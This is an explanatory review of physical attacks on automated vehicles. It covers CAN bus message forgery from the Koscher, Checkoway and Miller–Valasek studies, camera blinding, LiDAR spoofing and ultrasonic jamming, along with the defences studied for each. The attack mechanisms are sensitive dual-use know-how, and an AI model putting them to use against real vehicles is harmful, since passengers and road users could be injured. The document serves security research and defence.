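# Physical attacks on the sensors and internal networks of automated vehicles: classes of threat and how their safety risk is assessed

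## How an automated vehicle works and what counts as a physical attack

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving within stated conditions. The system builds a model of the road from cameras, laser and radio sensors and satellite positioning, and it uses small computers to control the steering and brakes. A physical attack is a deliberate act on the vehicle, its sensors, its wiring or its surroundings, carried out at the scene. This excludes attacks over the internet, such as breaking into the operator's servers. Examples of physical attacks include shining a light into a camera, putting tape on a road sign, connecting a device to the car's wiring and standing in front of the car.

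Automated vehicles already carry the public. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h. The car would cover that distance in a little over two seconds. Hard braking on a dry road takes about 14 of the 30 metres, which leaves roughly one second to detect the person, work out where they are heading and start to brake.

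An automated vehicle first has to perceive its surroundings. When a pedestrian is in view, a camera captures an image, and a neural network marks the person with a box, a label and a confidence score. Laser pulses reflected from the same person produce a cluster of points in three dimensions, and a second network puts a box around those points. Software combines the readings into one estimate, a step called sensor fusion. It then links the estimates over time, so that the system tracks one moving pedestrian instead of a series of separate detections.

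At the same time, localisation works out where the car is. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review), describe systems that locate the car, often to within centimetres, by combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and using a detailed map as the reference. The map holds the lanes and kerbs, so if the car's estimate of its position is a metre out, a person standing on the pavement can appear on the map to be in the roadway.

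Prediction software then estimates where the pedestrian will go over the next few seconds. Planning software compares that path with the car's own and produces a new trajectory, in this case a hard stop, which control software turns into commands. Electronic control units (ECUs), the small computers that run functions such as braking and steering, carry out these commands. In most cars, many of the ECUs exchange short messages over a Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared pair of wires on which every unit receives every message and the most urgent message goes first. CAN does not itself check who sent a message, a weakness researchers had exploited by 2010.

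Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct. Khan and colleagues call this a trust assumption, and it is why an error in one sensor can affect braking.

Commercial systems follow this outline loosely. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data over time, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. A separate onboard layer checks those trajectories. The model also includes a slower network, trained on images and language, for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. In August, Waymo (2026) described such networks as too slow for real-time control, so braking for the pedestrian depends on the faster part of the model.

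Research on attacks mostly assumes a more conventional design, with separate modules that run in sequence. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, leaves out systems in which one large neural network does most of the processing. Waymo describes its own design as somewhere between the two. The survey's chains of cause and effect are therefore useful for identifying what could go wrong in a car like Waymo's, but less useful for estimating how often it would.

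### What each sensor measures

Cameras are the sensors that pick up colour and lettering, so the car depends on them for traffic lights and signs. An ordinary single camera does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from the image. Darkness, glare, dirt and raindrops degrade the picture, and patterns designed for the purpose can make a neural network mislabel what it shows.

LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses:

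distance = speed of light × delay / 2

The formula divides by two because the pulse travels out and back. An echo that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the pulse left has covered 60 metres, so the pedestrian is 30 metres away. LiDAR works in the dark and measures shapes precisely, but it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. Rain, fog and road spray scatter the pulses, and highly reflective signs can distort the result. The sensor's main weakness to attack is that it infers distance from when light arrives, and an attacker's laser can supply that light.

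Radar works much like LiDAR but uses radio waves, and it also measures speed directly from the shift in frequency of the echo. It keeps working in fog and rain. Its resolution is coarser than a camera's or LiDAR's, which makes it harder to tell a pedestrian from a parked van behind them, though newer imaging radars reduce this difference. Like LiDAR, radar detects reflections of its own signal and may register an imitation of that signal as a real echo.

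Ultrasonic sensors measure distances of up to a few metres by timing echoes of sound. They are used mostly for parking and would contribute nothing at 30 metres. Soft or angled surfaces return little sound, and other sources of ultrasound can interfere with the sensors.

Satellite positioning (GNSS, of which GPS is one system) uses the timing of satellite signals to calculate the car's absolute position. These signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Tall buildings block or reflect them, and a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. Inertial sensors measure the car's acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, so they can keep updating the position estimate when satellite signals are lost, such as in a tunnel. However, small errors add up and the estimate drifts. Some kinds of sound or electromagnetic interference can also disturb these sensors.

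No single sensor covers everything, so manufacturers install several kinds with overlapping coverage. Waymo (2024) announced a sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars, and a range of up to 500 metres. According to Waymo (2026), LiDAR and radar in this system back up the cameras where their view is limited, and the cameras have their own cleaning systems.

In early fusion, the software merges raw or lightly processed data, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image, which requires precisely aligned sensors. In late fusion, the software produces a separate list of objects for each sensor, then matches the lists, usually by testing whether the boxes overlap enough. In both cases, the designer must decide how the system responds when data from the sensors conflict. If the system brakes when only one sensor detects an object, deceiving that sensor is enough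 to produce a phantom object, something the system detects that is not there. Requiring detections from two sensors means that blinding one may be enough to produce a missed object, something real that the system fails to detect. Real systems weigh the evidence more finely but still face this trade-off. Khan and colleagues found that only a few of the 48 studies they reviewed tested attacks on the fusion step, even though manufacturers count on it for protection.

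### Who takes over

Engineers and regulators describe automation by the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 has no driving automation. At Level 1 (driver assistance) and Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers, controls speed or does both while a human supervises. From Level 3 upwards, the system does the whole driving task and is called an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system (conditional automation) may prompt a person to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. A Level 4 system (high automation), such as a driverless taxi, must handle problems without a person taking over, but it drives itself only within stated conditions, for example in a particular city. A Level 5 system (full automation) has no such limits.

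To manage without the person, a vehicle that cannot continue safely enters a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 car that has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. A stop in the middle of the lane can also qualify. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives the examples of a motorway car that reaches the hard shoulder after a minor sensor fault and a slow urban shuttle that halts at once because its forward LiDAR is damaged.

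It is less clear how safe the stopping place must be. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a critique calling the term ambiguous. The UN's rules on automated driving refer to a "mitigated" risk condition, and proposed guidance for them accepts a stop in lane as one possible end state, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. In April 2026 SAE International proposed revising the part of the UN text on reporting cars that fail to reach this condition. Its rationale, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), was that the text requires no report when a car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define such a place. This gap is a problem for anyone assessing attacks, because an attacker may want the car to stop in an unsafe place.

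A human driver can see the road independently of the car's sensors. A false laser echo does not affect the driver's sight, and a driver who feels the car brake for no reason can press the accelerator. But drivers stop paying attention, and they need time to take over. With the pedestrian at 30 metres, the driver has about two seconds, less than the several seconds that a Level 3 system allows for a handover, so a driver waiting to be asked would probably not prevent that collision. A driver is more useful against problems that last or build up slowly, such as a covered camera, a position estimate that drifts towards the next lane, or a ring of people around the car.

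In a Level 4 vehicle, the ADS has to carry out the fallback with whatever sensors and computers still work, so an attacker who blinds the forward sensors also removes part of what the car needs to reach the shoulder. If the ADS can no longer steer or brake, a separate vehicle function may bring the car to a controlled stop in its path. Staff at a remote centre may be able to help, but they cannot wipe a lens or move an object off the bonnet. Cars in a fleet share hardware and software, so a method that works on one will probably work on the others, although the attacker still has to go to each car or to a road that it uses.

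### Faults, performance limits and attacks

Suppose the car does not brake for the pedestrian. The cause may be a fault, where a part did not work as designed, such as a failed LiDAR receiver or a loose connector. It may be a performance limit, where the sensors were all in working order but low sun and road spray hid the pedestrian. Or it may be a physical attack, such as somebody across the street pointing a laser at the camera. All three produce the same hazard, meaning vehicle behaviour that could lead to harm, and a bystander could not tell them apart.

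ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers performance limits and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. The division is practical because the three causes have different statistics. Engineers can estimate how often a connector fails or how many hours a year the sun sits low over a given road. They can also multiply the probabilities of independent outages. To illustrate, if two independent sensors are each out of action for one hour in 10,000, both are out together for about one hour in 100 million. This calculation fails if an attacker targets both sensors at once, because the outages are no longer independent. An attacker can also choose the time and place, and repeat whatever worked.

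The car may be unable to distinguish between the three. Zhang and colleagues use intensity to grade the errors that attacks cause, and the lowest grade is for errors that nobody can observe or that look the same as benign faults. Slowing down and stopping is a sensible response to an unexplained loss of camera data if the lens is dirty, but it could endanger the passengers if someone has covered the lens and is waiting beside the car.

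### Four classes of physical attack

The table sorts physical attacks by the point at which the act enters the system.

| Class | Examples | Access needed | Usual error | Usual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the sensor | Blinding a camera; spoofing LiDAR, radar or GNSS, that is, feeding it a false signal that it accepts as real | Line of sight or radio range; touch, for covering a lens | Missed object, phantom object or wrong position | Collision, sudden braking, leaving the lane |
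| Acts on the scene | Altered signs or road markings; objects placed by the road | The road or roadside, with no contact with the vehicle | Wrong label, wrong lane line, missed or phantom object | Breaking a traffic rule, collision, leaving the lane, sudden braking |
| Acts on the internal network or hardware | A device on the CAN wiring; a tampered or disconnected part | Hands on the vehicle, often before the trip | False message that ECUs accept as real, or loss of a function | Unintended braking, steering or acceleration; brakes or steering that do not respond |
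| Acts that block the vehicle | Surrounding the car; placing an object on or in front of it | Presence beside the vehicle | Often none: the obstacle is real | Car stranded in traffic, with passengers unable to drive away |

Some acts are hard to classify. A sticker on a camera lens counts as an attack on the sensor, while the same sticker on a stop sign counts as an attack on the scene, although both corrupt the image. A traffic cone on the bonnet blocks the car and may also hide part of its view.

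An error in the fourth column leads to the hazard in the fifth only under certain conditions, which Zhang and colleagues set out for 34 types of attack. Most of these chains of events end in braking, a collision or the car leaving its path. A misread sign makes the car break a rule only if no map data contradict the reading. A phantom object in the LiDAR data leads to a hazard only if the fusion step gives LiDAR more weight than the camera.

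For a false LiDAR echo to cause hard braking directly, the phantom object has to appear close in front of the car, and creating one within five metres of a modern sensor remains difficult. The survey rates an indirect attack as more feasible. In this attack, the phantom appears farther away and seems to move, the tracking software accepts it as a continuing object, the prediction software extends its path into the car's, and the planner brakes for the predicted conflict. Tracking can also bridge the gaps in an attack that succeeds in only some frames, because it keeps following objects that briefly disappear, such as a pedestrian passing behind a lamp post.

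Published research covers the attacks in the table unevenly. Both surveys concentrate on the sensor and the scene. Zhang and colleagues exclude network attacks, and the closest type to blocking that they include is one in which placed objects make the planner brake. Yet blocking requires the least of the attacker, who needs no equipment and no knowledge of the system. It also gives engineers little to fix in perception, since the car has correctly detected a person in its way and stopped.

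## Attacks through the in-vehicle network, 2010 to 2015

In a network attack, a false message on the car's wiring can apply or release the brakes even if the sensors measured the road correctly and the planner chose the right action. Researchers first showed this on ordinary cars, and many of the limits they ran into existed because a person was supposed to be driving.

### Why CAN accepts false messages

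The German parts supplier Bosch began developing CAN in 1983, as Foster and Koscher (2015) recount in *Exploring Controller Area Networks*. CAN treats every device on its shared wires, called a bus, as legitimate.

Each message starts with an identifier that indicates its content, such as wheel speed, and each ECU uses it to pick out the messages it needs. Sending every message to every unit saves wiring, because one message can serve the speedometer, the gearbox and the stability control at once. It also lets a device anywhere on the bus record all the traffic, so an observer can work out over time what each message does.

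A message's identifier also sets its priority. When two ECUs start transmitting at the same time, each sends its identifier bit by bit. A 0 electrically overrides a 1, so an ECU that sends a 1 and reads back a 0 stops and tries again later. The message with the lower identifier gets through undamaged, so a brake message is sent before a request to change the radio volume. An attacker can use the same rule for denial of service, which means stopping a system from working without controlling it. A device that sends top-priority messages without a pause keeps every other ECU waiting.

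Classic CAN has no field that identifies the sender. Each message carries a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message, to catch bits that electrical noise has flipped. But anyone who knows the formula can calculate a correct checksum for a false message. Some manufacturers put a second checksum or a running counter inside the message, and an attacker can imitate those too.

A false command usually competes with genuine ones, because the real ECU keeps transmitting. The outcome depends on how the receiving ECU handles the conflicting commands, and this differed between the cars researchers tested.

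ECUs also accept diagnostic messages, which mechanics' tools send to test or reprogram parts. These messages can shut off a cylinder or drain a brake line, so most ECUs ignore them once the car is moving faster than about 8 to 16 km/h.

### From the diagnostic port to the phone network

In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues (2010) reported the first comprehensive experiments on a complete car. They connected equipment to the diagnostic port, which US rules require and garages use. From there they could falsify the speedometer, stop the engine, and apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did with the pedal. Some safeguards meant to depend on speed did not work. During a drive on a closed course, the car's ECUs stopped communicating when commanded to, although the standard called for them to reject that command in a moving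 car. The team did not name the model, which others believe was a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu.

A year later the same two university groups looked for ways to break into a car's computer systems without touching the car. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues studied a moderately priced saloon with fewer than 30 ECUs. A doctored song on a CD, a garage's diagnostic tool, the Bluetooth connection and a call to the car's built-in phone each gave them complete control of those systems.

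An attacker could reach the brakes through the media player because some ECUs connect to more than one bus, and the team could reprogram those ECUs to pass messages between buses. Industry experts told the researchers that manufacturers separated the buses mostly for bandwidth and ease of integration, not for security as the researchers had once assumed.

The garage tool matters most for physical attacks. An attacker on the garage's wireless network could take over the tool and use it to infect each car that a mechanic connected to it. The team also wrote a version of the attack that spread from one tool to another.

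### What worked on the Ford, the Toyota and the Jeep

Neither university paper explained its attacks in detail. Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive and Charlie Miller, then at Twitter, set out to publish the full details of theirs, with a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) describes their work in 2012 and 2013 on a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius. They connected their own equipment to the network, assuming that an attacker had already found a way in.

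*A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) compared the designs of many vehicle models. Valasek and Miller used it to choose the target for a harder demonstration, the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which had many ways in, a simple network and several driver-assistance features. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015), they reached the Jeep's controls over the mobile phone network. The attack therefore falls outside the definition of a physical attack, but it ended, like the earlier ones, with false messages on the CAN wiring.

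| Vehicle and access | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, diagnostic port | Parking assist turned the steering wheel to any position | Ignored above about 8 km/h |
| Ford, diagnostic port | Flooding the network shut off power steering | Driver could still make gradual turns |
| Ford, diagnostic port | Brake pedal stopped working | Only below about 8 km/h |
| Ford, diagnostic port | Engine stopped | Worked at any speed |
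| Ford, diagnostic port | Headlights and brake lights went out | Had to begin at a standstill, then lasted at speed |
| Toyota, diagnostic port | Collision-avoidance system braked to a stop | Worked at any time |
| Toyota, diagnostic port | Lane-keeping system turned the wheel | Any speed, but only about 5 degrees |
| Toyota, diagnostic port | Parking assist jerked the wheel | Reverse gear and low speed only, until false gear and speed data removed both limits |
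| Toyota, spliced into the wiring | Car accelerated for a few seconds after the driver released the pedal | Unreliable; depended on the state of the petrol engine |
| Jeep, phone network | Brake pedal stopped working | Low speed only |
| Jeep, phone network | Parking assist turned the wheel | Low speed only |
| Jeep, phone network | No false braking through collision avoidance | Brake ECU turned the feature off |

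These attacks could do damage even at low speed. While testing the Ford, one of the researchers lost the brakes and hit the back of the garage. The attack on the Prius made its steering too jerky for anyone to drive the car remotely, but Valasek and Miller judged it enough to cause a crash at high speed.

Attacks on steering were new, because the university teams had worked on a car without computer-controlled steering. By 2010 some cars could park themselves or nudge the car back into its lane, which required the steering ECU to accept commands over CAN. Each such feature gave the researchers another function to misuse.

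The cars also handled contradictory messages differently. The Prius's brake ECU acted on whichever version arrived more often, so an attacker could override the real messages by sending enough false ones. The Jeep's brake ECU detected the contradiction and switched off collision avoidance. Valasek and Miller got around a similar check on the steering by first silencing the real parking ECU, but this required diagnostic messages, which work only at low speed. Miller later wrote in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (2019) that further research had given the pair control of steering and braking at speed.

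Before publishing, the pair demonstrated the Jeep attack on a reporter from *Wired*. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the reporter's account of pumping the brake pedal without effect as the car slid into a ditch. At the time, the researchers could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse.

*Wired* published the story on 21 July 2015. Three days later Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, nine months after the researchers had first told the company of a flaw. Sources differ on how many of those cars were open to attack. The 2015 paper estimates hundreds of thousands, while Miller's retrospective gives all 1.4 million. Both figures count vulnerable cars, and the researchers attacked only their own. On the day of the recall, the mobile operator Sprint blocked the connection they had used, so an attacker then had to be near an unpatched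 car.

### The objection that an attacker could just cut the brakes

Critics of the 2010 experiments pointed out that the attacker needed physical access to the car, and that anyone with such access could simply cut the brake lines. Manufacturers agreed. Toyota responded to the Prius work by saying that the industry's focus was "to prevent hacking from a remote wireless device outside of the vehicle". Checkoway and colleagues, who had worked on the 2010 paper, called the criticism justifiable.

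The objection is fair where the attacker wants to crash one car and does not care when, because hand tools can do that without months of studying messages. It is weaker where timing matters. A cut brake line leaks, and the driver may well notice a soft pedal or a warning light soon after setting off. Code in an ECU can wait for a chosen time, place or speed, and an attacker can trigger it by radio. Checkoway and colleagues made two cars more than 1,000 miles apart respond to one command at the same moment, though for safety the command only sounded a chime. The effects can also be temporary. The Ford's engine would not restart while the false messages continued but could run again after they stopped, which would make the fault hard for a mechanic to find.

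Network attacks can leave less evidence than a cut line. Koscher and colleagues planted code that would erase itself after a crash, and Miller wrote that the Jeep attack left almost no forensic trace. Other network attacks leave visible signs. When Miller and Valasek began to reprogram one of the Ford's ECUs and stopped partway, the interior lights flashed, even after a restart, until they reprogrammed the unit completely. A device in the diagnostic port is visible to anyone who looks under the dashboard.

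Speed of access is a more doubtful advantage. Plugging a device in under the dashboard looks quicker than crawling under the car, and a valet or car-park attendant has the opportunity, but none of these researchers compared the times. The infected garage tool is a better argument, because it lets an attacker reach many cars without going near them, while an attacker with cutters has to get to each one.

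Remote access changed the industry's response. In *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, Miller told Scientific American that "the big difference between our previous work and this work" was that it allowed remote attack. The Jeep attack showed that CAN's weaknesses mattered, since any route into the network could lead to the brakes. It did not show whether an attacker standing next to the car gains much from using the network, and methods for rating attacks still tend to mark an attack down if it needs physical access. That attacker's gain depends on delay, concealment, the number of cars within reach and the motive. Thieves, for example, want the car in working order, so they have since had good reason to connect to the wiring and none to cut the brakes.

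### Gateways, authentication and detection

A gateway is an ECU that connects separate parts of the network and passes on only permitted messages. A radio can then receive the car's speed without being able to send a steering command. A chip in the Jeep's radio acted as the gateway, but it did not check where new software came from, so Valasek and Miller got past it by replacing its software. Researchers at Keen Security Lab in China exploited the same weakness in a Tesla Model S in 2016. Tesla then added code signing, which makes an ECU reject software that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature. Miller doubts that the pair would have continued with the Jeep if its gateway had checked for such a signature.

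Gateways offer less protection against an attacker who can take the car apart. The Prius's acceleration messages did not appear at the diagnostic port, so Valasek and Miller spliced a cable into the wiring behind it. This takes longer than plugging in a connector, but the extra work does not stop a determined attacker. Manufacturers also cannot separate everything. Checkoway and colleagues rejected physically isolated networks as a solution because so many functions need ECUs on different buses to communicate.

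Message authentication adds the missing sender check. The sending and receiving ECUs share a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from the message and a counter, and the receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. A device spliced into the wiring does not have the key, so the receiver rejects its commands wherever it connects. The counter lets the receiver reject a genuine message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

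The main cost is space. A classic CAN message holds at most 8 bytes of data, and a full-length authentication code commonly takes 16. Designers therefore send only part of the code. With a code of *n* bits,

chance that one random guess succeeds = 1 / 2ⁿ

so a 24-bit code takes up three of the 8 bytes and leaves a guesser one chance in about 16.8 million. A newer version of the network, CAN FD, carries up to 64 bytes and eases the problem. The industry consortium AUTOSAR has standardised a scheme of this kind, called Secure Onboard Communication.

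The factory has to install the keys, and a garage that replaces an ECU has to give the new one the right key. The older locks on diagnostic functions show how key-based protection can fail. Valasek and Miller recovered the Ford's keys from the software that dealers use, and one of its ECUs issued the same challenge every time, so a recorded answer always worked. Authentication does not stop false messages from an ECU that an attacker has already taken over, since that ECU holds a valid key. It also does not prevent flooding, because a message without a valid code still occupies the wires.

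Intrusion detection looks for abnormal traffic. Most CAN messages arrive at regular intervals, so an attacker who has to send more messages than the real ECU disrupts the timing, and diagnostic messages are suspicious when the car is moving at speed. Valasek and Miller proposed a detector along with their first attacks. The Jeep apparently had no comparable system that reported to its maker. Miller recalled that the pair attacked it hundreds of times and it never sent Chrysler a report or took any significant defensive action. A detector is cheaper to add than authentication because the other ECUs can stay as they are. Its weakness is that someone has to decide how the car responds to an alarm. If the car only records the event, the attack continues, but if it shuts functions down, false alarms become a hazard and an attacker can trigger the shutdown deliberately.

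It is hard to establish how many cars have defences against these attacks. In 2019 Miller asked how many manufacturers sign the software of their ECUs, how many put a gateway between the diagnostic port and the steering, and how many run any detection on the CAN bus. The answers were not public, and Miller suspected that manufacturers did not share them with one another. Public figures by make and model were still lacking in 2025 and 2026. European approval rules now require manufacturers to address malicious messages on the internal network but let them choose the method, so an approved car may have all three defences or only some. Many older cars have none. A Jeep from the 2015 recall was only about eleven years old in 2026, and the software that closes its radio to the internet does not authenticate the messages sent to its brakes.

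### When the computer drives and nobody supervises

Several of the limits in the table worked only because a driver did most of the steering. The Prius could ignore lane-keeping commands beyond about 5 degrees, since the driver would handle any sharper bend. An ADS has to make every turn itself, so its steering ECU must accept large commands from a computer while the car is moving.

The ECU can still refuse commands that are too sharp for the car's speed. On a curve of radius *R*, a car at speed *v* has a sideways acceleration of

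a = v² / R

If the ECU capped lateral acceleration at 3 metres per second squared, it would allow a curve with a radius of about 10 metres at 20 km/h, enough for a street corner, but nothing tighter than about 260 metres at 100 km/h. The cap would prevent a violent swerve, but the car could still leave its lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, and at the capped acceleration it would drift that far in about three-quarters of a second. The cap also relies on a correct speed reading, and false speed data defeated the Prius's limit.

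The Jeep's response to contradictory messages would not be safe in a driverless car either. Turning off collision avoidance was sensible in 2014 because the driver still had a brake pedal. If the brake ECU in a driverless car stops accepting the computer's commands, nobody can brake. The car needs a second way to reach a minimal risk condition that does not depend on the same wires or keys, since flooding a shared bus would disable both. Miller's suggestion that a car under attack should warn the driver and disable its most vulnerable features has the same problem, because a driverless taxi needs those features to drive.

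A human driver is not a complete safeguard, admittedly: false brake messages held the Prius still even with the accelerator on the floor.

Driverless taxis also change who has access to the car. The objection that an attacker could simply cut the brakes assumes that either attack requires getting at someone else's car. A taxi passenger is allowed into the cabin, rides with no driver watching, and could leave a device behind that affects the next passenger. The passenger can't reach the brake lines from there but may be able to reach a diagnostic port. Operators can lock or disconnect the port, film the cabin and inspect the cars at the depot, and they usually know who booked each ride. Booking records are less useful if the device acts after a delay. If a car carries 20 parties a day and the device acts after three days, the operator has 60 bookings to investigate.

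## Blinding, jamming and spoofing of sensors, 2015 to 2020

Attacking a car through its wiring requires access to the car or its software, but an attacker can target its cameras and LiDAR from outside because these sensors have to let in light from the street, including the attacker's. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues tested how much equipment this takes. They attacked the Mobileye C2-270, a windscreen camera that warned drivers of vehicles and pedestrians ahead, and the ibeo LUX 3, a LiDAR with a range of up to 200 metres. They put the cost of their attack hardware below $60, although the LiDAR tests also relied on laboratory signal generators. All the tests took place indoors on stationary sensors.

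### Overexposing a camera

Each pixel in a camera collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, up to a maximum. Beyond that maximum, the pixel reads white whatever is in front of it, so software cannot distinguish a dark car from the pale road behind it. Cameras normally avoid this by shortening the exposure and reducing amplification, but the adjustment takes several frames and has a limit.

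Petit and colleagues shone lamps and a laser pointer at the camera, mostly from half a metre to two metres away. The laser washed out part of the picture whatever the lighting in the room. Most of the lamps had little effect in a lit room, where the camera had already reduced its sensitivity. In the dark, a white lamp that came on suddenly blanked the picture for less than two seconds before the exposure control adjusted. The control did not adjust to an infrared lamp at half a metre, so the picture stayed blank for the roughly five seconds the lamp was on and recovered 0.3 seconds after it went out.

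The resulting hazard is that the system can miss an object. The team played dashcam footage on a tablet in front of the camera and fed the system a speed of 130 km/h, at which a car covers 36 metres every second. When they switched the laser on, the warning display no longer showed the vehicle ahead.

It is less clear how far these results apply on a road. Light from a lamp spreads out, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance, and a lamp delivers a hundredth as much light at 20 metres as at 2 metres. A laser beam spreads much less, but the attacker has to aim it. In these tests, the beam was 1.5 mm wide at half a metre and the lens was about 5 mm across. The team suggested that a tracking device could hold the beam on a moving car, but did not build one.

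A year later, in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, Yan, Xu and Liu tested another camera on a bench. A lamp shining into the lens whitened the whole image, and a laser blinded the camera for about three seconds. Holding the laser within half a metre for a few seconds destroyed part of the image chip. An infrared lamp had no effect, which the researchers attributed to a filter in the camera. An attack that blinds one camera may therefore not affect another.

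Petit and colleagues proposed a removable infrared filter, which would help only by day because the camera needs infrared light to see at night. They also proposed lens materials that darken under an intense beam, and extra cameras with overlapping views. Extra cameras take up space and need careful alignment. A laser pointer can hit only one lens at a time, but a military dazzler with a beam up to 12 cm wide might cover several.

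### Timing a false echo

An attacker who controls when light reaches a LiDAR controls the distance it reports. By the range formula, which halves the round trip,

error in distance = speed of light × error in delay / 2

A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres, and an error of 100 nanoseconds moves it by 15 metres.

Petit and colleagues placed their LiDAR one metre from a wall, picked up its pulses and sent delayed copies back to it. False walls appeared at about 40, 50 and 70 metres. The sensor's own tracking software classed them as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars. But it tracked them poorly, giving one false wall three identity numbers in less than half a second. A planner that needs a stable track might not act on such an object.

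These phantom objects were always farther away than the attacker, and none came closer than 20 metres. The researchers attributed this minimum to a 64-nanosecond lag in their equipment, which they equated with 20 metres. However, they did not halve the distance to account for the signal's round trip. The lag therefore explains just under 10 metres, and something else must explain the rest.

In *Illusion and Dazzle*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) overcame this limit on a different sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. Its pulses followed a fixed pattern, so the team could predict when a pulse would come and time a false echo to look like an early return from it. With the attacking device 12 metres away, false points appeared between the device and the sensor.

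The team produced at most ten points at once, spread over an angle of two degrees. Two degrees spans about 1.9 metres, roughly the width of a car, at a distance of 55 metres, which is the braking distance from 60 mph (97 km/h) in the British government figures they cite. They argued that a car would have no time to check whether the points were real. They inferred this without running any software that turns points into objects.

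The same experiments showed how to blind a LiDAR. A strong enough light source of the right wavelength can saturate its receiver, so that additional light no longer changes the output. A weak source produced random false points only in its own direction, within an angle of about 20 degrees. A strong one erased everything in one sector, including a metal plate about 40 cm across placed in front of the sensor. Light striking the curved glass cover at an angle also produced points in directions other than the source's, probably through reflection or refraction. An attacker in the next lane might use this to disturb the sensor's view straight ahead.

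### Whether false points make a car brake

False points become a hazard only if the perception software groups them into an object and the planner reacts. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested both steps on Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. They improved the laser equipment until it could reliably place about 60 points, then added those points to LiDAR data Baidu had recorded on roads in California.

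In their first attempts, the researchers replayed recorded false points, tried 100 different directions and then 100 random shapes, but Apollo reported no obstacles. A real vehicle nearby can return as many as a thousand points, and the neural network did not classify 60 scattered points as a vehicle.

The team then used an optimisation program to search for arrangements of points that the network would detect as an obstacle. With 60 false points, it produced a false obstacle two to eight metres ahead in about 75% of attempts. The method exploited a weakness in how Apollo prepared its data. Apollo flattened the three-dimensional points into a grid seen from above, which discarded some of the height information, and the network merged the false points with ordinary reflections from the ground. One obstacle built from 20 false points contained 283 points in all. Filtering out the ground first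 would stop those reflections from adding to the false obstacle.

In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle made a moving car stop from 43 km/h within one second, a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared. Most cars can't brake that hard even on a dry road. The simulator carried out the plan without modelling the car's physics, so the result shows that the planner commanded an emergency stop, but not how hard the passengers or the car behind would have been hit. In a second simulation, a false obstacle kept a car waiting at a red light from moving after the light turned green. Apollo would steer round a stationary object only if it had at least 15 metres to do so. The second attack seems more plausible on a street because the target is stationary, but a person could also block the car by standing in front of it, without using a laser.

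Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of Apollo's network, and they did not aim at a moving car. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) presented an attack that needed no knowledge of the model and proposed a defence based on occlusion. A solid car blocks the laser from reaching whatever is behind it, so a detected car with visible road behind it is suspect. The check needs no change to the neural network, but it gives no protection against false points that are consistent with occlusion.

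### Ultrasound and radar on a production car

Yan and colleagues tested some attacks on complete cars, including a Tesla Model S. They jammed the ultrasonic parking sensors by masking the real echo with ultrasonic noise.

In the laboratory, eight separate sensors responded to the same attack in two opposite ways. Some treated the noise as an echo and reported an obstacle right in front of them, which could cause a needless stop. Others treated it as background noise and raised their detection threshold to suppress it, but lost the real echo as well, which could cause a collision.

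The cars behaved like the second group. Models from Audi, Volkswagen, Ford and Tesla stopped warning of an obstacle they had just detected. The Tesla drove into the obstacle when it was parking itself or moving without a driver in "summon" mode. Jamming summon mode required a device within a metre of the car, but the team could disturb the Tesla's parking display from 10 metres. Low parking speeds limit the damage, but a car could still seriously injure a small child behind it. Covering an object in sound-absorbing foam also hid it from the sensors, without any transmitter.

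Spoofing the ultrasonic sensors worked less well. The sensor acts on the first echo, so a false echo has to arrive before the real one, and cars vary the timing of their pulses. The team could make an obstacle appear where there was none, but usually the readings just fluctuated.

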